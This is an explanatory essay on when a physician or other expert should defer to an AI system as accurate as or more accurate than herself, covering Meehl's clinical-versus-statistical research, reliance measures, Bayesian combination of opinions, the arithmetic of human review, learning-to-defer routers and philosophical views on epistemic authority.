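# When to Defer to an AI System That Is as Good as, or Better than, the Expert Using It

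## What it means to defer to an AI that matches the expert

Deferring to an AI system means adopting its answer because the system gave it, without settling the question oneself. People often defer to doctors, engineers and tide tables, usually because they know too little to answer as well themselves. It is harder to say when it makes sense for an expert to defer to a system that does the task about as well as she does, or better. Researchers have compared experts with statistical formulas since 1928. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can read a patient's notes and write a diagnosis. The question now extends to them because they match or beat trained physicians on some tasks.

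Suppose a physician reads a chest scan and takes a small spot on the lung for an old scar. An AI system rates the same spot a probable cancer. The hospital has several hundred earlier scans of this kind with diagnoses settled by biopsy or later follow-up, and on those the system was right at least as often as she was. She has five options. She can accept the system's answer and order a biopsy. She can override it and send the patient home. She can combine the two answers, for instance by putting the chance of cancer between her estimate and the system's. She can get a further check, such as a second radiologist's reading or a repeat scan in three months. Or she can stop reviewing scans of this kind and let the system's answers stand, both for this patient and in all future cases.

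The physician can blend her probability with the AI's, and doing so can change whether a biopsy is worth doing, but she still has to choose between a biopsy and no biopsy. Grove and Meehl (1996) made this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, in reply to clinicians who said that they used both their judgment and the formula. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school still has to admit him or reject him.

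The physician can also accept the system's answer without deferring to it. If the system's flag makes her look again and she notices a ragged edge that a scar would not have, she has changed her mind on the evidence. She defers if she orders the biopsy only because the system has a good record. She can do this without accepting preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. In both cases, an observer would see her switch to the system's answer. Researchers call this observable use of advice "reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Someone who has little trust in a system may still have to rely on it.

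### Peer-level and superior systems

A peer-level system is about as accurate as the expert user on a defined class of cases, and a superior system is clearly more accurate on that class. The definitions are limited to a class of cases because a profession involves many tasks. A radiologist reads dozens of kinds of scan, advises surgeons on which scan to order and explains results to frightened people, and a system that matches the radiologist on lung nodules may not match them on the rest. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) also rates models task by task, and reserves the word "mastery" for tasks on which nobody disputes the model's superiority, with chess as the standard example. Superiority is seldom that clear in medical diagnosis, because patients vary widely and people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. For example, a physician and a system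 might both get 90 scans in 100 right, but differ in a way that matters a great deal to patients, because the system misses cancers while the physician orders needless biopsies.

Even "lung nodules" may be too wide a class. The patient with the spot might also be a 45-year-old smoker who had part of a lung removed ten years ago, and the system's record could differ across those groups. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The probability we assign to a person depends on the group we place her in. Grove and Meehl dismissed most objections to formulas but granted that this problem is real. They still thought averages were relevant to an individual. A patient who asks how often an operation succeeds would not be satisfied to hear that percentages do not apply to her because she is unique.

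To compare themselves with the AI, experts also need a record of their own accuracy, and they often do not have one. Grove and Meehl imagined 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the hundred clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has never counted how often she was right and wrong has no grounds for believing she is one of them.

A patient who trusts her doctor is in a different position from the physician with the scan. The patient usually has no diagnosis of her own, so nothing alerts her when the doctor is wrong. When the physician's reading conflicts with the system's, she knows that at least one of them is mistaken and which case to look at again, and she has the training to do so. In Chignell and colleagues' scheme, experts can supervise a strong model and decide whether to take its advice, while ordinary users often lack the expertise to judge whether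 the advice is acceptable. But the expert's ability to check the system is limited, and this matters more as systems improve, because a system that is better than she is will sometimes be right in ways that look wrong to her. Chignell and colleagues describe a "zone of uncertainty" where the model's skill comes close to the human's and it is hard to say which of the two should do what.

### How a disagreement can turn out

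If the physician and the system give the same answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on it or reached that answer on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in an experiment in which 46 people from the general public sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's advice and then answered again. Following a scheme by Schemmer and co-workers, the experimenters looked at cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. These cases have four possible outcomes, shown here with the physician's scan.

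| Outcome | First answer | Advice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct self-reliance | Right | Wrong | She reads a scar, the system flags cancer, she keeps to her reading, and the spot is a scar. |
| Over-reliance | Right | Wrong | She reads a scar, the system flags cancer, and she switches. The biopsy finds only scar tissue. |
| Correct AI reliance | Wrong | Right | She reads a scar, the system flags cancer, and she switches. The biopsy finds a tumour. |
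| Incorrect self-reliance | Wrong | Right | She reads a scar, the system flags cancer, and she sends home a patient who has a tumour. |

Incorrect self-reliance is also called under-reliance. The wider literature uses "over-reliance" more loosely than the table does. Raees and Papangelis apply it to any acceptance of incorrect advice, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also includes delegating a decision to a system when that is inappropriate. The table's narrower definition has the advantage of counting only errors that the advice caused, which excludes cases where a physician would have been wrong anyway.

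Two rates summarise the table: the share of the physician's wrong first answers that she corrects when the advice is right, and the share of her right first answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong. Researchers call a score of 1 on both appropriate reliance. This ideal is an awkward fit when the system is better than its user. A physician who accepts everything the system produces scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, and Raees and Papangelis say that this is not appropriate reliance, since she is merely complying. But it may still serve her patients well. If the system is right on 95 scans in 100 and she is right on 85, accepting everything gives 95 correct answers. She improves on that only if her overrides correct more errors than they introduce. The two rates measure how well a person tells good advice from bad, and a person can be poor at that and still get excellent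 results by relying on a very good source.

Most of the evidence on these rates comes from people without expertise. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and two tested users with knowledge of the domain or of AI. A novice's first answer is often a weak guess, so novices lose little by switching to the AI's answer.

### From Meehl's formulas to language models

In a 1928 study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess followed 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and that they were undecided about a sizable fraction of the men. In 1943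 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used two variables, an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had both numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They were about as accurate as the equation when predicting for women and less accurate when predicting for men.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the clinician in all of them, after later critics corrected one result that Meehl had scored for the clinicians. Meehl also described a kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, because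 the injury is decisive but too rare to be included in an equation fitted to past evenings at the cinema.

Nobody disputes the broken-leg example, but its practical importance depends on how often experts who override a formula have such a reason and how often they only believe they do. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl tallied, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, while no study gave the formula the extra information. Sixty-four studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about equal and eight favoured the clinicians, where a win required a gap roughly like that between 50% and 60% correct. The extra information may have helped clinicians match the formula in some of the ties, as Grove and Meehl allow, but it seldom put them ahead. The project's full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average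 advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%, with a substantial win in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

Much of this literature is about peer-level systems. Grove and Meehl thought that ties should count for the formula because it was cheaper. Meehl had once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply an equation. Chignell and colleagues point to consistency to explain why such simple equations kept up with trained people. A person's predictions, unlike a formula's, shift with mood, illness and forgetfulness. Human variation helps the expert keep her lead when it reflects accurate knowledge of odd cases, but the formula does better when the variation is mostly noise.

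Meehl's formulas took a fixed list of inputs and returned one prediction that somebody could later mark right or wrong. The first wave of experiments on reliance on AI was similar. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), these studies surged around 2020 and typically used models that predict a single label. Researchers could count how often people switched to the advice, or measure how far they shifted a number towards it. A language model may instead produce a treatment plan with ten steps, eight of them sound. The physician can take some steps and drop others, and competent colleagues may disagree about which are sound, so the case no longer fits neatly into one of the four outcomes.

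Language models also give reasons, which parole tables did not. An expert can check those reasons without redoing the whole case, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that the most useful aids support this kind of verification and need not make the system fully transparent. Language models also change the broken-leg problem. A count of 21 factors cannot account for an unforeseen fact, but a model that reads the whole chart can use the fact if someone wrote it down. The physician's advantage is then increasingly limited to what was never recorded.

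### Where systems matched physicians in 2026

The clearest recent evidence that such systems exist is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026). The study used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) each listed possible diagnoses from the text alone at three stages of the patient's stay. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, when the records held the least information, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.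 On this measure, with the same patients and doctors throughout, the model was superior at triage but hard to distinguish from the better physician at admission.

The other five experiments used written vignettes, teaching cases or published case reports, and most of them tested o1-preview, an earlier version. In five vignettes about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On 20 virtual patients, it earned a perfect mark for presenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 attempts, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But on the same set, it was not significantly better than the attending physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On six older diagnostic cases, it scored 97% to the physicians' 74%, but with so few cases the estimated gap ranged from just below zero to about 41 points,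 which is too wide to tell whether the model was better than the physicians or only as good. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the *Science* title and abstract don't use the word "superhuman".

The emergency-room result deserves the most weight because it used real records that had not been cleaned up, but it has weaknesses. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, so what counted as right was partly a matter of opinion. Brodeur and colleagues point out that physicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is, which the text did not include. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that spoke of outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions",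 when the task was to write a second opinion and nobody was managing a patient in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a practical version of the reference class problem. The study did not analyse where the model made its errors, so a physician whose patient is elderly or speaks no English cannot tell from it whether the 67% applies to that patient.

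## The arithmetic of accepting, overriding and checking

Suppose the system in the lung-scan example is right on a share *a* of scans and the physician on a share *h*, and every spot is either a scar or a cancer. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the system is wrong as often on the scans she misreads as on the scans she reads correctly. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The system alone is right on a share a(1 − h) of all scans, and she alone is right on a share h(1 − a). In a disagreement, the chance that the system is right is therefore

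a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

If the system is right on 90% of scans and the expert is right on 80%, they disagree on 260 scans in 1,000. The system is right on 180 of those, or 69%, and she is right on the other 80. If she knows nothing else about the case, she should accept the system's answer.

When the system is as accurate as the physician, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being right in a disagreement, whether both are right 60% of the time or 95%. If both are 90% accurate, they agree on 820 scans in 1,000 and are right on 810 of them. Each is right on half of the other 180, so a repeat scan or a second radiologist is far more useful on those scans than on the 820 where they agree.

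The 69% is also an average over two kinds of disagreement, and the system's accuracy can differ a lot between them. Suppose three spots in four are scars, and each party is as good at recognising scars as cancers. If the system reports a scar and the physician reads cancer, the system is right 87% of the time. If the system flags cancer and she reads a scar, it is right only 43% of the time, because cancers are rarer and a larger share of cancer flags are false alarms. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, derive the general rule for a person who cares only about being right. The system's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the physician's are 4 to 1, so the system's are 2.25 times as good. If the odds of the more common answer are better than 2.25 to 1 before anyone looks at the scan, the best policy is to give that answer in every disagreement. Here those odds are 3 to 1,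 and the policy gets 91.5% of scans right, against 90% for always following the system.

### Shared errors

The physician's and the system's errors are unlikely to be independent when both look at the same image, because a faint tumour behind a rib, for example, is hard for both. The table holds the system's accuracy at 90% and the physician's at 80%, and varies only how many scans in 1,000 they both get wrong.

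| Both wrong | They disagree | System right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 67% | 100% |
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 69% | 97% |
| 50 | 200 | 75% | 94% |
| 80 | 140 | 86% | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 89% |

As the errors overlap more, the physician has less reason to override the system and less reason to feel reassured when it agrees with her. In the bottom row, she misreads every scan that the system gets wrong, so all her overrides are mistakes. The top row is the favourable extreme, where one party is always right when the other is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove more generally, in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, that if the system's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, a decision maker who is unsure how good each source is can still follow a strategy that is guaranteed to improve expected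 results.

### When the less accurate party should win

The shares *a* and *h* are averages over many scans, but the physician has to decide about one. A system that is right 90% of the time overall may be only 70% confident about this spot, while she is 95% confident in the opposite answer. If both confidences are calibrated, the evidence is independent and scars and cancers are equally common, she can put 0.7 and 0.95 into the formula in place of the averages. The chance that the system is right then falls to 11%. Under those conditions, she should override whenever she is more confident than the system. But people are often poorly calibrated, and a physician who feels 95% sure may be right far less often.

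She may also know something that the system did not, as in the broken-leg example. At 69%, the odds favour the system by 2.25 to 1. To reverse them, she needs a fact that is more than 2.25 times as likely to turn up if she is right as it is if the system is right. Suppose she finds a five-year-old film from another hospital that shows the same spot, unchanged since then, and such a film would turn up for 60% of scars and 3% of cancers. The film is 20 times as likely if the spot is a scar, which moves the odds to about 9 to 1 in her favour. This works only if she had not already used the film to reach her first reading, because otherwise she would be counting it twice.

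### Adding two opinions together

If both parties can state a probability, the physician does not have to pick one of them. The odds of cancer are the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer. By Bayes' theorem, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the patient has cancer than if she does not. The physician started from the base rate and multiplied its odds by the likelihood ratio of her own evidence, so dividing her odds by the base odds recovers that ratio. The same goes for the system. Multiplying the base odds by both ratios gives

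combined odds = physician's odds × system's odds ÷ base odds.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log-odds (combined) = log-odds (physician) + log-odds (system) − log-odds (base rate).

The base rate has to come off once because both opinions already include it.

Suppose 20% of spots like this one are cancers, the physician puts the chance of cancer at 40%, and the system puts it at 80%. As odds, these are 0.25, 0.67 and 4. The combined odds are 0.67 × 4 ÷ 0.25, or about 10.7, which is a probability of 91%. A simple average of the two estimates would give 60%. The combined probability is higher than either estimate because both the physician and the system found evidence of cancer. The physician thinks a scar is more likely, but her reading of the scan still doubled the chance of cancer from 20% to 40%.

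The rule can give a badly wrong answer if the evidence is not independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where the physician and the system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of being ill. Two independent flags raise that to 83.1%. If both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds almost no information, and a physician who multiplies as if they were independent may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

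Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and model a person who always makes it. They measure overlap as the share of the system's evidence that the human already has. Even a weak system helps her if the overlap is below one half, but above one half a weak system makes her decisions worse, because the double-counting does more harm than the new evidence does good. They measure the strength of each source by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. In their illustration, the human's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. With an overlap of two-thirds, she and the system together do better than either would alone only if the system's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.1 times hers. Above that range, she does better to leave the decision to the system. With an overlap above three-quarters, there is no range in which combining them is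 best, and the better of the two should decide alone.

These thresholds hold only if the human never learns to discount the overlap. Amin and colleagues also show that seeing the system's answer cannot make a person worse off if she combines the evidence correctly, however much the answer overlaps with hers. They leave measuring the overlap in a real profession to later work, so nobody can yet say whether the overlap in radiology is above or below one half.

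### When review raises accuracy

Hospitals often have a person review a system's answers before anyone acts on them. Suppose the reviewer corrects a share *d* of the system's errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. In N cases the system makes (1 − a)N errors, so she gains d(1 − a)N right answers. It also gives aN right answers, of which she loses f·a·N. Review raises accuracy only if the gain is larger than the loss, that is, if

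d / f > a / (1 − a).

Suppose a system is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors (*d*) and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers (*f*). She fixes 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy drops from 90% to 89.5%. Her ratio of *d* to *f* is 8, and it would have to be above 9, the ratio of right answers to errors, for her changes to improve accuracy.

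The required ratio rises steeply as systems improve. It is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A system that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. The same reviewer would fix four of them and spoil about 50 right answers. Even a reviewer who fixed all ten would lower accuracy if she spoiled more than ten of the 990 right answers.

If a reviewer always substitutes her own independent answer, *d* equals *h*, *f* equals 1 − *h*, and the condition reduces to *h* > *a*. So an expert who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results, but only by overriding selectively. At 80% accuracy, her ratio is 4 if she always prefers her own reading. To get above 9, she has to accept the system's answer in many of the cases where they disagree and override it only when she has unusually good grounds.

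The same arithmetic applies to AI pipelines in which one model reviews another's work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares reviewers that accept or reject a language model's answers, which the model then revises. When the model reviewed its own work, it caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little damage, mainly because the answering model ignored 83% of the false rejections. If it had acted on all of them, accuracy would have fallen below the level with no review.

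Planners can miss this problem if they assume reviewers make no mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) works out which cases to send to people under a limited review budget, and treats every human label as correct. This sets *f* to zero, so the condition holds however good the system is. The paper acknowledges the assumption and leaves imperfect reviewers to later work, but a hospital that used the method unchanged would overestimate what its reviewers add.

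### Unequal losses and the price of checking

The review condition counts every error the same, and in medicine a missed cancer is usually much worse than a needless biopsy. Let G be the average harm that a correction prevents, B the average harm that a spoiled answer causes and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile if

d(1 − a)G − f·a·B > c.

Suppose the system cleared all 1,000 scans in the example as scars. Its 100 errors are then all missed cancers, and the reviewer's mistakes are all needless biopsies. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, catching 40 cancers prevents as much harm as 400 needless biopsies would cause, and she causes only 45. She makes the answers slightly less accurate but leaves the patients much better off. Her review is worthwhile if the burden of reviewing a scan is less than about a third of the harm of a needless biopsy.

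Unequal losses also change what to do about a single patient. With the ten-to-one ratio, a biopsy is worth doing whenever the chance of cancer is above one in eleven, or about 9%. In the earlier example, when the system reported a scar and the physician read cancer, the system was right 87% of the time. That leaves a 13% chance of cancer, so the physician should order the biopsy even though the system is probably right.

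*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as time spent searching for a mistake. A worker reads a draft from an AI system until further searching is no longer worth the time. In the main example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to undo the damage if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, which is five minutes divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching an error. While the error rate is above that level, a better system shortens the checking but does not reduce the errors in the finished work. If one draft in ten is wrong, the best plan is to check for about 12 minutes, and if one in a hundred is wrong, for less than one minute. In both cases about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error, because the worker stops once the remaining risk falls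 to that level.

In this model, it is much worse to trust the system too much than too little. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes on a typical draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the damage from missed errors is counted. A worker who believes it is ten times the true value loses about seven minutes. Lijo assumes that checking never spoils a good draft (*f* = 0), so the model overstates the benefit of checking. The exact figures also depend on how quickly a search finds errors. He tested two predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but it switched between checking nearly everything and nearly nothing, while the model predicts a gradual change. When he understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief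 and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

When a task has many steps, the timing of checks also affects how long the work takes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervised AI agents through tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as online shopping and image editing. Tasks took 229 seconds on average when people checked at intermediate points chosen by a model, against 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. With intermediate checks, people spent more time confirming steps but less time tracing mistakes and redoing work.

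### More than two possible answers

A physician who makes a diagnosis from scratch may have dozens of candidates to choose from, so when she and the system disagree, both may be wrong. Suppose again that the system is right 90% of the time and the physician 80%, with independent errors, and that they never pick the same wrong answer. They now disagree on 280 cases in 1,000. The system is right in 64% of these, she is right in 29%, and both are wrong in 7%. Agreement becomes much stronger evidence, because two wrong answers chosen from many options seldom match. In practice some wrong answers are popular, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be under these assumptions.

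A reviewer who spots an error also knows the right answer if there are only two possible answers, but when there are more, she may replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Only the errors she corrects count towards *d*, so *d* can be much lower than the rate at which she detects errors.

The log-odds rule extends to questions with more than two possible answers if there is a record of the expert's past answers. The calculation multiplies the system's probability for each possible answer by how often the expert gives her present answer when that possibility is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the system puts cancer at 50%, infection at 40% and a scar at 10%, and the physician says infection. Her record shows that she says "infection" for 70% of infections, 10% of cancers and 20% of scars. The products are 0.28 for infection, 0.05 for cancer and 0.02 for a scar, so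 the probability of infection rises to 80% after rescaling. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) introduced this method and found on image-labelling tasks that it could improve accuracy even when the human was less accurate than the model.

The method again assumes that the person and the system make their errors independently. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 29,000 labels that 145 people had given to images. The people and the system saw the same images, and the best-calibrated version of the system never gave the best combined result. When the system has already extracted what an image contains, the human's label adds little, but the formula still counts it as new evidence. In a later test, the system saw photographs of skin lesions, while a simulated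 human saw only the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion. With this separate evidence, the best-calibrated version did give the best combined result. The paper also cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed rule for merging calibrated confidences is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse of its sources.

### Why a rational user may accept the less accurate answer

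So far the physician has wanted only the best result for the patient. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models what she will do if she also wants to avoid effort. She sees the system's answer and either accepts it or solves the case herself. The system's answer is right with probability P_AI, and her own would be right with probability P_H. She receives a reward γ if the final answer is right and a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving the case herself takes effort, which lowers her payoff by λ whether or not she succeeds.

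If she accepts, she can expect P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β. If she solves it, she can expect P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. Accepting is at least as good for her when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

The last term is the accuracy she will give up to avoid the work. Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort is 0.2. A user who would be right 85% of the time on her own then accepts any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. She knows both probabilities and makes no mistake in reasoning. Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, which is fair if her reward and penalty are smaller than what is at stake for the patient. If they already reflect the full stakes, she may be right to save the effort for another case.

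Their remedy is a bonus θ for solving a case oneself and getting it right. The condition for accepting becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ) / (γ + β),

and a bonus of λ / P_H cancels the effort term exactly. In the example that is about 0.24. The difficulty is that an employer can rarely observe either λ or P_H.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories with the help of an AI system. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for each picture they solved themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only where the system's confidence was below 50%. The first group accepted the system's answer without trying the picture 51% of the time, the second 13% and the third 20%.

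Accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the constant bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The paper reports both differences as statistically significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise scores, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be well within chance for groups of 60. The targeted bonus had a larger effect on pictures that people usually get right and the system had got wrong, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. Some participants also gamed the scheme by choosing to solve a picture and then entering the system's answer to collect the bonus. Such answers made up 45% in the constant-bonus group and 17% in the group without a bonus, where they presumably reflect honest agreement. The participants were not experts and the stakes were pennies, so the experiment is stronger evidence that pay changes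 reliance than it is for any particular bonus for physicians.

Blame can have the same effect as effort. In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, a person may lose more by being wrong alone than by being wrong along with the system. Suppose 60% of spots are scars and the physician is right 80% of the time. She gains 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for being wrong along with the system, and loses 5 for being wrong after overriding it. She will then follow every answer from a system that is right just over 67% of the time, even where the evidence makes her own answer 75% likely to be right. Her accuracy drops to the system's 67%. With a slightly less accurate system, she would still override some answers and would be right 77% of the time.

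Getting people to check a system's answers becomes more expensive as the system improves. Suppose checking a case takes a reviewer 1 unit of effort and lets her catch half of the errors. If the system is wrong on one case in ten, checking prevents an error in one case in twenty, so she needs a reward of at least 20 units per correct answer. If it is wrong on one case in a hundred, she needs at least 200. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that, in general, if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) credits Bastani and Cachon with a related finding from 2025, that more reliable AI can make human vigilance harder to reward.

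### Routing each case to the person or the machine

A hospital can also take the choice out of the physician's hands and have an algorithm decide who reads each scan. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The word runs in the opposite direction from its use so far, because here the machine "defers" when it passes a case to the human. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector", or router, decides whether to use that prediction or to ask the expert. If all errors are equally bad, the best router sends a case to the expert when

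probability that the expert is right on cases like this > the classifier's probability for its best answer.

Content moderation works roughly this way. A model removes posts that plainly break the rules, and people handle the ambiguous ones.

To train a router, a hospital needs past cases that record the information the system will see, the correct answer, and the expert's own answer. Many hospitals keep the scans and eventually learn the diagnoses, but the expert's independent reading is harder to obtain once she sees the system's advice as she works. Training cannot directly minimise the number of wrong answers, because that number changes in jumps, so it minimises a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag introduced a substitute that leads to the best classifier and router with enough data. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) uses a version with several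 experts, each with a fee. If an expert's fee were worth ten points of accuracy, the router would choose a system that is right 80% of the time over an expert who is right 85% of the time.

Since the system either decides a case or hands it to the expert, she has no advice to over-rely on, but she also can't combine the system's evidence with her own. Amin and colleagues add that these methods treat the expert's performance as fixed. The router is trained on how physicians read a mix of easy and hard scans, and they may well read the hard ones differently when those are all they receive.

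A more fundamental limit is that the router has only the classifier's information. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) notes that the expert can beat even the best possible classifier because she may know things that the classifier does not. Suppose a group of patients look identical in the records. The physician has treated half of them for years and is right about those 95% of the time, but she is right about the others only 65% of the time, so her average is 80%. The system is right on 85% of the whole group, so the router sends it every one of these patients. If the router had a record of which patients she had treated, it would send those to her and the rest to the system, and 90% of the answers would be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that in general no router can recover this loss without access to the hidden information. They also point out that as the expert's knowledge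 becomes finer, the router needs ever more detailed information about where she is better, and a router that had all of it might be able to make her predictions without her.

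## Should the system's verdict replace one's own reasons or be added to them?

The calculations so far treated the physician's reading as evidence to weigh against the system's. Philosophers who study authority disagree about whether she should weigh her own reading at all. Suppose she called the spot a scar because its edge is smooth and it lies next to an old rib fracture. The system then reports a probable cancer, and she knows the system is more accurate than she is on scans like this one. According to preemption, she should believe the system's report and stop using the edge and the fracture to judge what the spot is. According to the total evidence view, she should keep both reasons and add the report to them, even if the report counts for much more.

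Philosophers developed both views for laypeople who consult human experts. A layperson's reasons are often so poor that she loses little by dropping them, but a physician's are usually good, so it matters more to her which view is right.

### The argument from track records

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed preemption for laws and commands, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to beliefs. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it. The person does not have to forget those reasons. The physician can still use the smooth edge to show a student what scars tend to look like, but may not use it to decide whether this spot is a scar.

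Raz argued from track records that the verdict should replace one's own reasons. He imagined someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's verdict some weight. She does as well as the authority when she ends up endorsing its verdict, but makes mistakes at her old rate when she still contradicts it. She therefore does best if she lets the verdict decide every time. The earlier example, with a system that is right on 90% of scans and a physician who is right on 80%, gives the same result. If the physician always accepts the system's answer, she gets 900 scans in 1,000 right. If she keeps her own answer in 65 of their 260 disagreements, and has no special skill at choosing which, she loses 45 right answers and gains 20, which leaves 875.

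Critics doubt that people are always unable to tell when an authority is wrong. Jennifer Lackey suggests that one should defer except when one is certain that the authority is wrong. Defenders of preemption reply that anyone who can reliably spot an authority's mistakes is better placed than the authority on those cases, so it was never an authority on them. This reply keeps the principle true, but a physician cannot apply the principle until she knows which cases those are. The track-record argument assumes that physicians cannot override the system selectively enough to gain by it, but that is a question for experiments.

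Arnon Keren, who himself defends preemption, has pointed out that one can also make fewer errors than the authority by suspending judgment in some of the disagreements. The physician and the system agree on 740 scans and are wrong on 20 of them, an error rate of 2.7%, compared with 10% for the system alone. But the other 260 patients still need a decision.

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend preemption with a different argument, based on two ways of losing a justified belief. Suppose Fred sees widgets that look red. If a colleague gives him strong evidence that they are white, he has a rebutting defeater, a contrary reason that outweighs his own. If the colleague instead tells him that a red lamp is shining on them, he has an undercutting defeater. The widgets may still be red, but he can no longer go by how they look. Grundmann uses the red light to explain undercutting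 defeaters in *Preemptive Authority*. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an authority's verdict undercuts a layperson's reasons in the same way, because it gives her grounds to think that someone better at evaluating her evidence has already done so. If she adds her own evaluation, she counts the same evidence twice.

This argument applies to the physician only if the system had her evidence and is better than she is at evaluating it. Both may be true of the smooth edge and the rib fracture, which are visible in the image. But the system did not have the five-year-old film from another hospital, so its verdict gives her no reason to ignore that film.

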